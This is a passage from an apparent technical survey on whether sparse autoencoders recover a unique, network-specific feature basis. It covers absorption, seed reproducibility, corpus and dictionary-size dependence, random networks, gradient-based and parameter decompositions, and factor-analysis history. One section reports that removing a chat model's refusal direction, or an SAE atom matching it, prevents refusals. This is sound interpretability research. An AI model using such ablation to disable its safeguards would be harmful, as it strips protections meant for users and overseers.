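Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known remedy. Their loss is the sum of the losses of several nested dictionaries, each consisting of the first m atoms for a different value of m. The smallest dictionary therefore has to reconstruct the activations without the other atoms. Suppose it contains the dog atom but not the labrador atom. If the dog atom were inactive on labradors, the smallest dictionary's squared error on each labrador would be 2, compared with 1 if the atom were active. This extra error can outweigh the gain in sparsity from absorption.

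The remedy assumes that the most general concepts are also the ones that rebuild the most activity with few atoms. The analyst has to choose the number and sizes of the levels. The smallest dictionary has too few atoms, which makes it prone to hedging, so its dog atom would probably include some of the labrador direction. The hedging experiments showed that reweighting the levels can balance the two problems but does not remove either. As the 2026 survey points out, building in a hierarchy does not show that the network uses it.

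Matching-pursuit encoders choose atoms one at a time, subtracting each atom's contribution before choosing the next. Costa and colleagues found that such an encoder captured hierarchical structure in artificial data that ordinary SAEs missed. This works best when concepts at different levels have nearly perpendicular directions, because subtracting the parent then leaves the child intact. But the encoder does not remove the incentive for absorption. If the dictionary contains an atom along d + r, that atom's inner product with a labrador activation is √2, while d and r each have an inner product of 1, so matching pursuit would choose the joint atom and stop. In an artificial benchmark with a hierarchy of 16,384 features, these encoders reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features poorly.

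*C²R* (2026) instead attributes splitting and absorption to measuring sparsity separately for each input. It adds a loss term that encourages consistency across inputs, which reduced both effects without worsening reconstruction. It assumes that a concept should be encoded the same way wherever it occurs.

Independent subspace analysis requires independence only between groups of sources, and looks for the subspace that each group spans. In the dog example, it would try to identify the plane spanned by d and r. It would not determine whether the basis for that plane should be "dog" and "labrador" or "labrador" and "other dogs", because both pairs of directions span it.

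Data can show which components are dependent and so belong in the same group. If the features for labradors and other dogs were independent, they would coincide about 75 times in a million tokens. They never do, so their dependence would be easy to detect. It is harder to decide where a group should end. Dogs are related to other animals, animals to farming, and farming to the weather, so strictly independent groups could be very large.

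### Training that reaches neither solution

Most of these results describe the best possible dictionary. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested what training produces when features are nested. The study takes up an open problem from Lionel Levine's research agenda, which includes a proof that with two nested features, the best dictionary has one atom for the parent and one for the joint direction. Plascencia aimed to map which combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size lead an SAE to recover the true features and which lead it to merge them.

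The artificial data had 256 features in 64 dimensions. Without nesting, an average of 8 were active at a time. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with the specified procedure, covering 10 of the 165 planned settings, and another 3,300 with a faster procedure, covering all 165. None of the SAEs achieved full dictionary recovery, defined as a cosine of at least 0.95 for every feature, and none merged a pair of features.

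In the 200 main runs, the reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the typical feature's best match had a cosine of only 0.47 to 0.73, compared with about 0.35 for random atoms. The codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Doubling the training time made almost no difference in the setting with the best alignment among dictionaries of the right size.

Changing the proportion of nested pairs had little effect, but this does not show that nesting is harmless, because the SAEs recovered almost no correct atoms even when no features were nested. Nested children were also much rarer than other features, so the effects of nesting and rarity cannot be separated. The failures also do not show that the features were impossible to find. The compressed sensing condition holds here for any C up to about 2.3, and 1.9 was sufficient in the experiment by Bruckstein and colleagues. The learned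 codes were so dense that the study is better evidence about training this type of SAE than about what sparsity can identify.

### A unique basis with no atom for dogs

In the dog example, the optimal dictionary has one atom for labradors and one for all other dogs. This dictionary is unique up to the order of its atoms, so it is statistically identifiable, but its atoms do not match the features "dog" and "labrador". A unique basis can therefore differ from the concepts that people or the network use.

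"Labrador" and "other dog" are arguably good concepts, since they describe the activations exactly. The activations alone can't show that "dog" is more real than "other dog", so the evidence has to come from how the network uses the activations. If a later layer takes the inner product with d, the result is 1 for every dog, including labradors. That layer uses "dog" as a single variable, even though no atom is active on all dogs.

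Interventions can test for this, but they may not distinguish directions within a family. Zhang and colleagues added parent directions to the residual stream of a small Pythia model, which made words for the parent category more likely. Adding child directions had the same median effect, so the experiment is evidence for the family's subspace but not for any particular axis in it.

The network might also not separate concepts that people separate. Small networks trained to compress correlated features sometimes merge them. A dictionary with one atom for the merged features would then describe the network correctly, even though the text contained two concepts.

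## Repeated training on the same data: do independent runs find the same features?

If activations determined a single sparse dictionary, and training always found it, every SAE trained on those activations would learn the same atoms. Researchers test this by training several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, which change the starting weights.

### Matching atoms and comparing codes

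Two runs may find the same atoms in a different order, so researchers first have to pair them up. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose one run has atoms at 0 and 10 degrees in a plane, and another has atoms at 5 and 90 degrees. Both atoms in the first run are closest to the one at 5 degrees, so matching each to its nearest neighbour gives an average cosine of 0.996. The best one-to-one pairing also has to use the atom at 90 degrees, which lowers the average to 0.58. For real SAEs, however, Paulo and Belrose found that the two methods usually choose the same partner.

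The average cosine should be compared with the value expected by chance, which is much higher in few dimensions. Two random dictionaries of 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions would have an average cosine of at most about 0.15. Song and colleagues tested SAEs on 16 planted atoms in 8 dimensions, where random atoms would score about 0.6. The average cosine with the true atoms was 0.97 for a TopK SAE and 0.63 for an ordinary ReLU SAE, so the ReLU SAE did little better than chance.

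Once the atoms are paired, researchers can also compare the two runs' codes for an input by dividing the number of atoms active in both runs by the number active in either. If each run uses 40 atoms and 23 of them match, the overlap is 23/57, or about 0.40.

### Why one study found 42% and another 0.80

In a study first released in January 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Each run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features of two runs twice, once by their atoms and once by their encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, two runs shared 42% of their features. The 30% reported earlier came from SAEs with about 131,000 atoms, trained on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

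Even with nine seeds, about 35% of a run's features had no match in any other run. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the feature it was paired with in another run (cosine 0.10) responded to short fragments inside longer words.

Song and colleagues reported an average cosine of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms, trained on 500 million tokens of residual-stream activations from Pythia-160M. They tried a range of settings for each type of SAE and reported the settings with the highest agreement across three runs.

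The use of two different measures explains some of the difference, but not all of it. A pair with a cosine of 0.69 adds 0.69 to an average, but isn't counted as a match if the threshold is 0.7. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the average cosine was 0.72 for features that had the same partner in both pairings and 0.33 for the rest. The overall average was therefore below 0.72, so the SAEs that Song and colleagues trained did agree more.

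Dictionary size probably explains part of the remaining gap, because Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow, and theirs were twice as large. The amount of training data does not explain it, since longer training increased agreement and they used 16 times as many tokens. Selecting settings for high agreement must have helped Song and colleagues, but Nelson and colleagues got a similar result, 0.81, without such selection, using TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms on the same model.

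An average of 0.80 can hide large differences between features. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the average ranged from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. They also had a language model rate the similarity of paired features' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. So a cosine of 0.5, though far above chance, usually doesn't mean that two runs found the same feature.

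### Which features recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and counted how often each feature recurred, again using a cosine threshold of 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% recurred in at most 5%. Features that rarely recurred tended to respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tor", while those that nearly always recurred more often responded to phrases or grammatical constructions, such as "so as to". Removing unstable features damaged the network's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

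Stability depended heavily on the type of SAE. With about the same number of active atoms, ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK, but Song and colleagues found them less stable. One likely reason is that many atoms in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were almost never active, which lowered the average stability.

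Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Very few features recurred across runs, although automatic explanations of the features could still score well. This is good evidence that the agreement between runs on the trained model reflects something in its activations, because the same SAE architecture and training procedure produced very little agreement on the random model.

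They suspect that unstable features arise when runs learn different axes for the same subspace, which would be the rotation problem confined to part of the space. The unstable atoms did occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace found in one run fitted the unstable atoms of other runs well. But that subspace had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, and a random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of the squared length of a typical vector.

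They also tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Eight features were active at a time. In about half of the samples, at least two of them came from the plane, and sparsity then does little to determine the axes there. The 80 features outside the plane recurred almost every time, while those in the plane recurred about a quarter of the time. However, the matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If the SAEs had learned 20 atoms spread around the plane, nearly all would have matched. Many of the learned atoms must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane, so a different choice of axes within it can't fully explain the low recurrence.

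### Stable atoms, unstable codes

To prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, Nelson and colleagues use a dictionary in which two different pairs of atoms span the same plane. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, and two can be active at a time. The activation (3, 3) is the sum of the first two atoms at strength 3, and also of the last two at strength √5. One run could use the first pair and another the second, with no active atoms in common and the same error. The full construction puts every atom in a space of only k dimensions, which is far more extreme than any dictionary a real SAE is likely to learn, so the proof does not show that this ambiguity occurs in practice.

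The restricted isometry property would rule out such cases. Nelson and colleagues use a weaker version that covers only combinations of atoms in the data. For two randomly chosen activations, the property must hold for every code that uses only atoms active in at least one of their codes.

To estimate how close a dictionary comes to this, they sum each listed atom's squared cosines with the others, then average the sums. The average is zero if all the atoms are perpendicular, and would be about 79/768, or 0.10, for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions. They also use it as a penalty during training.

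#### The near-identifiability theorem

Their main theorem applies to two SAEs that both satisfy this property and rebuild almost every activation with a squared error of at most ε. It also requires enough variety in the codes:

- For every atom, two randomly chosen inputs must sometimes share that atom and no other.
- Any two atoms must sometimes appear in separate inputs that have no active atoms in common.
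- The strengths within each active set must vary enough to fill a region of positive volume.

The two SAEs must then have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to a signed permutation, and the remaining differences shrink to zero as ε does. As in the earlier proofs, active sets that share only one atom determine that atom's direction.

Nelson and colleagues originally used a weaker version of the last condition, which required only one sufficiently varied batch of codes for each active set. They found that this was not enough when they formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof compares inputs that share an active set in both SAEs, so the codes must be sufficiently varied within that smaller group.

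Real SAEs are far from the limit in which the theorem guarantees agreement. On Pythia-160M, the squared error was 15% to 18% of the activation's squared length, so an activation of length one would have an error e of about 0.4. Even if two SAEs had the same dictionary, the earlier bound of 2e/√(1 − δ) would allow their codes to differ by about 0.8 or more.

#### Results on artificial data and Pythia

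Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the standard TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. The first was a two-signed TopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. The second was the isometry penalty, and the third was an encoder that revises its code over five steps to correct for overlaps between atoms. The artificial data came from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions.

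| SAE | Artificial data: squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | Pythia-160M: squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Two-signed TopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

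On the artificial data, part of the improvement comes from removing a mismatch between the standard TopK SAE and the data. The true strengths could be negative, so a standard TopK SAE would have needed two opposite atoms for each planted one. It had 4,096 atoms and would have needed 8,192.

The rest of the improvement came mainly from the encoder. When Nelson and colleagues kept the two-signed SAEs' dictionaries but computed the codes with matching pursuit, the overlap between runs was 0.914, compared with 0.487 for the SAEs' own encoders. The dictionaries could already give consistent codes, but the one-step encoders failed to produce them.

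On Pythia, two runs with standard TopK typically shared about 23 of their 40 active atoms (a code overlap of 0.398). With two-signed TopK, they shared about 31. Adding the isometry penalty then lowered the overlap, even though it reduced the average sum of squared cosines from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value for random atoms. On DINOv2, an image model, the penalty raised code overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

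The five-step encoder rebuilt Pythia's activations best but gave the least stable dictionaries and codes, and the same happened on DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining problem is mostly optimisation. Alternatively, the activations may not have exact sparse codes, in which case a more flexible encoder may find more ways to fit them. On the artificial data, where exact codes did exist, better reconstruction and better agreement went together.

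### Separating ambiguity from poor training

Runs can disagree even if only one dictionary fits the data best. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) list four conditions under which an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually find the same features as one trained on all of it. Both must have the same objective, their training samples must represent the full distribution well enough, training must approach the best solution, and every best solution must contain the same features. Only the last condition is about identifiability. If two SAEs disagree, at least one condition has failed, but the disagreement doesn't reveal which. In the planted-feature tests by Korznikov and colleagues, for example, training caused BatchTopK's failure, since TopK succeeded on the same kind of data.

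Ghosh and colleagues also tested how agreement depends on the amount of data by comparing SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They used the same criterion for shared features as Paulo and Belrose. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the proportion of shared features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction error was close to that of the 500-million-token SAE much earlier, so a low error is poor evidence that the features have stopped changing.

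SAEs may agree because they started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of paired features, and in two of them the feature has the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of atoms, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had the same initial weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, had started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed contributed to the close matches others had found between SAEs for neighbouring layers.

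Runs with different seeds can also share errors. In the synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, ordinary SAEs had an average cosine of 0.57 with each other but 0.48 with the true atoms. Runs can also match the true features better than they match each other. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs twice as many atoms as there were planted features, the best matches to the true features had an average cosine of 0.95, while the dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.77 with each other. Song and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a practical lower limit on accuracy, but Wang and colleagues' result is a counterexample.

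### Making runs agree

Some researchers add constraints that make different runs more likely to learn the same features. Wang and colleagues designed *ordered SAEs*, which extend the few nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs to every dictionary size. The loss covers the first atom alone, the first two, the first three and so on, which encourages the most useful atoms to come first.

They state a theorem that, when the true sparse codes are unique and non-negative, this loss recovers the true atoms in order of frequency. But the order that minimises the loss also depends on how strongly each atom is active. Suppose two perpendicular atoms never appear together, and one is active on 60% of inputs at strength 1 while the other is active on 40% at strength 10. Using only the more common atom leaves an average squared error of 40, while using only the rarer one leaves 0.6, so the loss is lower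 with the rarer atom first.

Ordered SAEs worked well on artificial data, where they raised the average cosine similarity with the true atoms to 0.81 and between runs to 0.66. On Gemma 2 2B, they agreed less between runs on average than Matryoshka SAEs, although roughly the first thousand atoms agreed more.

Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, restrict each atom to the convex hull of the data, making it a weighted average of real activations. According to Nelson and colleagues, this made dictionaries more stable. The original work was on image models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations but could not get competitive reconstruction.

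A constraint can increase agreement without making the atoms more accurate. In the earlier example, the network's activation was d for most dogs and d + r for labradors. Any weighted average of these activations contains at least as much of d as of r, so a strict archetypal SAE could not learn r as an atom. Every run would agree in leaving out r, even if the network used it as a separate feature.

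## Changing the data, the network or the dictionary size: whose basis is it?

The architecture has no preferred rotation of the residual stream, so any axes that sparsity or independence singles out must come from the distribution of activations. That distribution depends on both the network's weights and the texts it processes, so changing either could change the basis that the uniqueness theorems identify.

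### One layer and two corpora

Suppose a layer with fixed weights and two-dimensional activations is run on two corpora. In the first, the activations are mixtures of two independent sources along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each non-zero on 1% of tokens. In the second, the sources have the same distributions but act along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both corpora meet the theorems' assumptions, so each determines a unique pair of axes, up to order, sign and scale. The network is the same, but one basis is rotated 45 degrees from the other. If we ignore signs, the two bases are still just close enough to pass the usual matching threshold.

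Suppose that three-quarters of the tokens come from corpus 1 and the rest from corpus 2. The non-zero activations lie on four lines, except on the rare tokens where two sources are active. If a dictionary has only two atoms and uses one at a time, its squared error is lowest when the atoms are the axes of corpus 1 rotated by about 9 degrees in either direction. With equal amounts of both corpora, the best rotation is 22.5 degrees. No atom matches a source in either case. A dictionary with four atoms can include all four directions and exactly fit every token with at most one active source.

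If the basis changes between corpora, the network might have no basis of its own, or it might have one large dictionary that each corpus partly reveals. If it has one large dictionary, SAEs trained on different corpora should share many atoms, and larger SAEs should keep most of the atoms that smaller ones find.

### Changing the data

Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and their refusals depend heavily on one direction in the residual stream. Researchers estimate this direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested whether SAEs capture it. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same settings and 400 million tokens each. The tokens came from the Pile, a general text collection, for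 one SAE and from conversations with chatbots for the other.

A single atom from the chat SAE reconstructed the refusal direction better than 32 atoms from the Pile SAE. The chat atom responded at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, while the closest Pile atom responded to mentions of harm, such as "bomb". Removing the chat atom's direction from the network prevented refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. The Pile SAE therefore missed a direction that the network uses.

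Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. The SAE trained on the base model with chat data captured the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model version. They tested only one small model and trained one SAE per combination, so they could not measure how much of the difference came from random seeds.

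Their explanation is that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, and an SAE with about 32,000 atoms reduces its error more by representing something common. This would also explain the finding in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) that SAEs trained only on medical text learned more specific medical features than SAEs trained on broad data. If the explanation is right, a large enough SAE trained on the Pile would find the refusal direction too.

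*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) develops this idea. It assumes that one dictionary of M atoms gives an exact K-sparse code for every possible text, and that some texts use each combination of K atoms in sufficiently varied proportions. The dictionary must also preserve enough of the length of sparse codes. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary that meets this length requirement can represent every text with fewer than K active atoms, and any that has fewer than M atoms needs at least 2K active atoms for some texts. The choice of corpus then affects only which atoms a limited dictionary learns. If an SAE with m atoms comes close to the lowest possible error, it recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common.

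This guarantee covers few atoms. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number covered grows only as √m. If it is proportional to 1/i, as it is for words under Zipf's law, the guarantee covers almost no atoms unless the SAE is nearly as large as the true dictionary. Support for the theory therefore comes mainly from experiments.

Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across collections, with a cosine of at least 0.7. At most 15% of principal components matched, but this is a weak baseline, because components with similar variances can rotate into each other after a small change in the data. Two SAEs trained on the same data are a better comparison.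 Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features matched between two such SAEs, though on a different kind of model and with a stricter criterion. Some of the mismatch between collections may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs.

Features that two SAEs share could still be less useful on new text than the network's own representation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. These features transferred inconsistently to new datasets, and within a dataset they did worse than classifiers trained directly on the residual stream.

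### Changing the dictionary size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to divide into smaller parts. To test for completeness, they compared SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small by *stitching*, which means inserting an atom from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the atom adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the atom has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

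Of the 1,536 atoms in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 atoms. One of the 657 responded to "make sure", and its nearest atoms in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, but we would also expect this if they learned the most common part of a large dictionary.

The evidence about divisibility is a bigger problem for that view. Leask and colleagues took an SAE with 49,152 atoms and trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, to rebuild those atoms from a dictionary of 2,304 parts. Using about four parts per atom, it explained 55% of the atoms' variance. Four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 6% of the variance of vectors with no structure, so the atoms have parts in common. An atom for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words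 starting with a capital E. The parts also resembled the atoms of SAEs about the same size as the meta-SAE. This suggests that a large SAE uses some of its extra atoms for combinations, such as "blue square", of features that a small SAE represents separately.

But the meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, so the parts it found don't fully account for the Einstein atom. The meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary whose size and sparsity an analyst chose, so there is no more reason to think its parts are indivisible than to think the atoms it was trained on are.

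Peng and colleagues found more stability. In their SAEs with 4,096 atoms, about 70% of atoms had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 atoms. They also found that a general feature can disappear and then return. As the SAEs grew, the best feature for the prefix "a" became less accurate because features for longer prefixes took over some of its cases. In the largest SAEs, the best feature became more accurate again.

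This recovery may be due more to sparsity than to size. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active atoms in their smallest SAEs and 128 in their largest, and when they allowed 128 in all of them, the initial loss of accuracy disappeared. The sparsity rule probably also explains part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, who trained their GPT-2 SAEs with a penalty on activity. Such a penalty favors combining features and causes the endless splitting in Dorrell's analysis of very large dictionaries. Peng and colleagues instead limited the number of active atoms, with no benefit for using fewer than the limit.

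Even their theorem for nested features does not identify every direction. It guarantees that a large enough SAE will have features active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child. But if a is the parent's direction and b is the child's, b − λa can replace b for any positive λ, because raising the parent's strength whenever the child is present gives the same activation.

### Changing the network

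In the revised version of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the weights. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They scored a sample of features from each SAE by how well a language model's descriptions predicted which tokens activated them.

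| Version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model | Token embeddings | Other weights | Interpretability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Well above chance |
| Randomised | Random, but fixed for each token | Random | Similar to trained |
| Randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random | Similar to trained |
| Control | New random vector at every occurrence | Trained | Near chance |

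The control has trained weights, but its input vectors carry no information about the text. The randomised models have random weights and input vectors that do carry this information. High scores therefore depended on the structure of the text and did not require trained weights. This result was weaker for the smallest models, where features from random networks scored lower than features from trained ones.

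The features also differed in ways the scores did not capture. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features. In random models, most features in every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore do not conclude that SAEs find nothing that trained models have learned.

Sparse structure can pass through random weights because linear maps preserve it. Suppose x = Dz plus noise, where z is sparse. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z plus W times the noise. The code z is unchanged, and the dictionary is now WD. If W is invertible, any set of atoms that was linearly independent remains so, and the conditions for a unique dictionary still hold.

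Text is sparsely coded from the start because the model gives each token in its vocabulary its own embedding vector. Each token therefore activates exactly one atom out of tens of thousands, whether the vectors are trained or random. Attention then multiplies vectors from earlier tokens by fixed matrices and adds weighted averages of the results, which produces further sums of a similar kind.

Feedforward layers are nonlinear, so this argument does not cover them. Heap and colleagues tested an example with three heavy-tailed sources in a plane, where the data form visible arms, and the arms remained after the data passed through a random two-layer network. Random layers may also create sparse structure. When the researchers fed a random network either sparse data or Gaussian noise, SAEs reconstructed the two sets of outputs with nearly the same combination of accuracy and sparsity. The researchers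 leave open whether preserving or creating sparse structure matters more in transformers.

A random network, which has learned nothing, could therefore have an identifiable basis inherited from the text. But very few features of a random network recurred across runs in the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues.

### Is the training distribution the natural choice?

One reply is that the choice of text need not be arbitrary. The weights were shaped by training on a particular distribution, so if the network has features, they are presumably suited to that distribution. The two-corpus example treats the weights as fixed and the corpora as interchangeable, but training on corpus 1 might never have led a network to represent the diagonal directions of corpus 2.

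Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, go further and train SAEs on text that the network generates from only the beginning-of-text marker. Once the sampling procedure is fixed, the weights alone determine the distribution of this text, so any basis identified from it belongs to the network and doesn't depend on an outside corpus.

The results support the idea only in part. For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, two runs shared 29% of their features when trained on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% on three collections of instructions, which differ from the model's training data. Text generated by a smaller Pythia model gave 23%. But ordinary web text did at least as well as self-generated text. In four of five other models, the model's own text gave the lowest agreement, although the differences were mostly small.

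A chat model also has more than one training distribution, because it trains first on general text and later on conversations. If an SAE has too few atoms to represent everything, someone must decide how much weight to give each stage, and the best axes can depend on that decision, as they did when we mixed the two corpora. Kissane and colleagues found that general text was a poor choice for studying refusal, even though it usually makes up most of a chat model's training data.

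Using the right distribution also doesn't ensure that the network uses the structure in it. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a network that receives two numbers, x and y, which in its data always lie on a complicated curve. The network treats the two numbers as unrelated, but its activations lie on a transformed version of the curve, and a sparse dictionary would find segments of it. They distinguish *features of the activations*, which describe the distribution, from *features of the model*, which the network's computations use. The theorems on sparse and independent sources can show only that features of the activations are identifiable.

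### Criteria based on computation

Another reply is to look for the basis in what later layers do with the activations. A modest version starts with an existing SAE and checks its atoms against the weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated which output tokens each atom makes more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of atoms favoured a coherent group, such as variants of "trust", although this proportion depends on the thresholds they chose. They then removed such atoms on real text in two larger models. Removing one changed the score of its top token more than removing a control atom did in 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer.

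The network clearly responds to these directions. But the controls were at a disadvantage, because the atoms were chosen for their strong connection to particular tokens and the effect was measured on those same tokens. Like the earlier removal test on Pythia models, this test cannot rule out slightly rotated atoms.

A more ambitious approach is to derive the basis from the computation itself. In one of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples, ten neurons respond to a number x, and the next layer takes a weighted sum of their activations, w·a, to approximate x². As x varies, the ten activations trace a curve, and nothing about the curve alone singles out w. But the gradient of the output, which measures how the output changes when each activation changes slightly, is w for every input.

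The *local interaction basis*, developed by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses gradients in this way. It first applies PCA and discards directions in which the activations do not vary. It then applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to the gradients, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they affect the next layer, and discards those with no effect. The method worked on small networks. In one that had learned modular addition, groups of strongly interacting features corresponded to the different frequencies the network used. The method failed on language models, where interactions between features became only slightly sparser than with PCA in a model with a million parameters, and no sparser in GPT-2 Small. Apollo found no interpretable features in either model.

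They suspect superposition, since the method returns at most one direction per dimension. SVD also shares the weakness of any method based only on variances and correlations. Suppose the layer after our two-dimensional one applies ReLU to each coordinate. Every non-zero gradient then points along (1, 0) or (0, 1), whichever corpus we use, as we would want from a basis that belongs to the network. But if the two outputs are active equally often, SVD cannot distinguish these axes from any rotation of them, although a method that looked for sparse structure in the gradients could.

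Parameter decomposition instead splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple components uvᵀ, each of which multiplies u by the dot product of v and the activation. The weights alone cannot determine these components, because if W = UVᵀ, then W = (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ for any rotation Q. This is the original rotation problem, with components in place of sources.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, select components by how the network behaves. Their method, VPD, requires that as few components as possible matter for each input. It also requires that removing the others in any combination, even one an adversary chooses to do the most damage, changes the output little. This is a stronger test than removing one feature at a time. They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and obtained interpretable components, with less feature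 splitting than they found in transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

Requiring few components per input makes the basis depend on the data again. Suppose the next layer's matrix is the identity. It can be written as the sum of two components that read and write along the coordinate directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), or as the sum of two that do so along the diagonals. Inputs from corpus 1 usually need only one component of the coordinate pair, while inputs from corpus 2 usually need only one of the diagonal pair. The diagonal pair remains the sparser choice on corpus 2 even if a ReLU is then applied to each coordinate, because an activation along (1, 1) needs both coordinate components but only one diagonal component, and no other common activation in corpus 2 needs more diagonal components than coordinate ones. The gradients still point along the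 coordinates, however, so two reasonable definitions of what the network uses give different bases.

Scaling is another difficulty. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in Gemma 2 2B, then tested whether a language model could pick out the one example in five on which a component was not active. The language model succeeded 20% of the time, which is chance, compared with 62% for components found by the paper's own method. The paper also applied its method to a matrix in a model with 8 billion parameters. But the method decides when each weight component is active by using a sparse code for the activations, much like an SAE's, so its components are not independent evidence that the network uses the axes that a sparse dictionary finds.

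## The precedent of econometrics and factor analysis

Psychologists and economists had to choose among rotations of hidden variables long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. Both fields found that non-Gaussian data can settle the choice, but economists still disagree about how far to trust the result.

### Simple structure in factor analysis

Factor analysis explains people's scores on many tests in terms of a few hidden abilities, called factors. Each score is a weighted sum of the factors plus a part specific to that test. The weights, which psychologists call loadings, form a mixing matrix.

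Suppose three verbal tests each load 0.8 on a verbal factor and 0 on a numerical factor, while three numerical tests do the reverse. After a 45-degree rotation, every test loads 0.57 on one factor, which we might call general ability. The other factor contrasts verbal with numerical skill, with loadings of 0.57 for the verbal tests and −0.57 for the numerical tests. Both sets of loadings imply a correlation of 0.64 between tests of the same kind and 0 between tests of different kinds.

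The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation with "simple structure", meaning as many zero loadings as possible. The first description has six zeros and the second has none. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) recounts Thurstone's surprise at the "storm of protest from the statisticians". Charles Spearman and others objected that every rotation fits equally well, and in 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved this for Gaussian factors. On this view, simple structure is only a convention for making the results easier to read.

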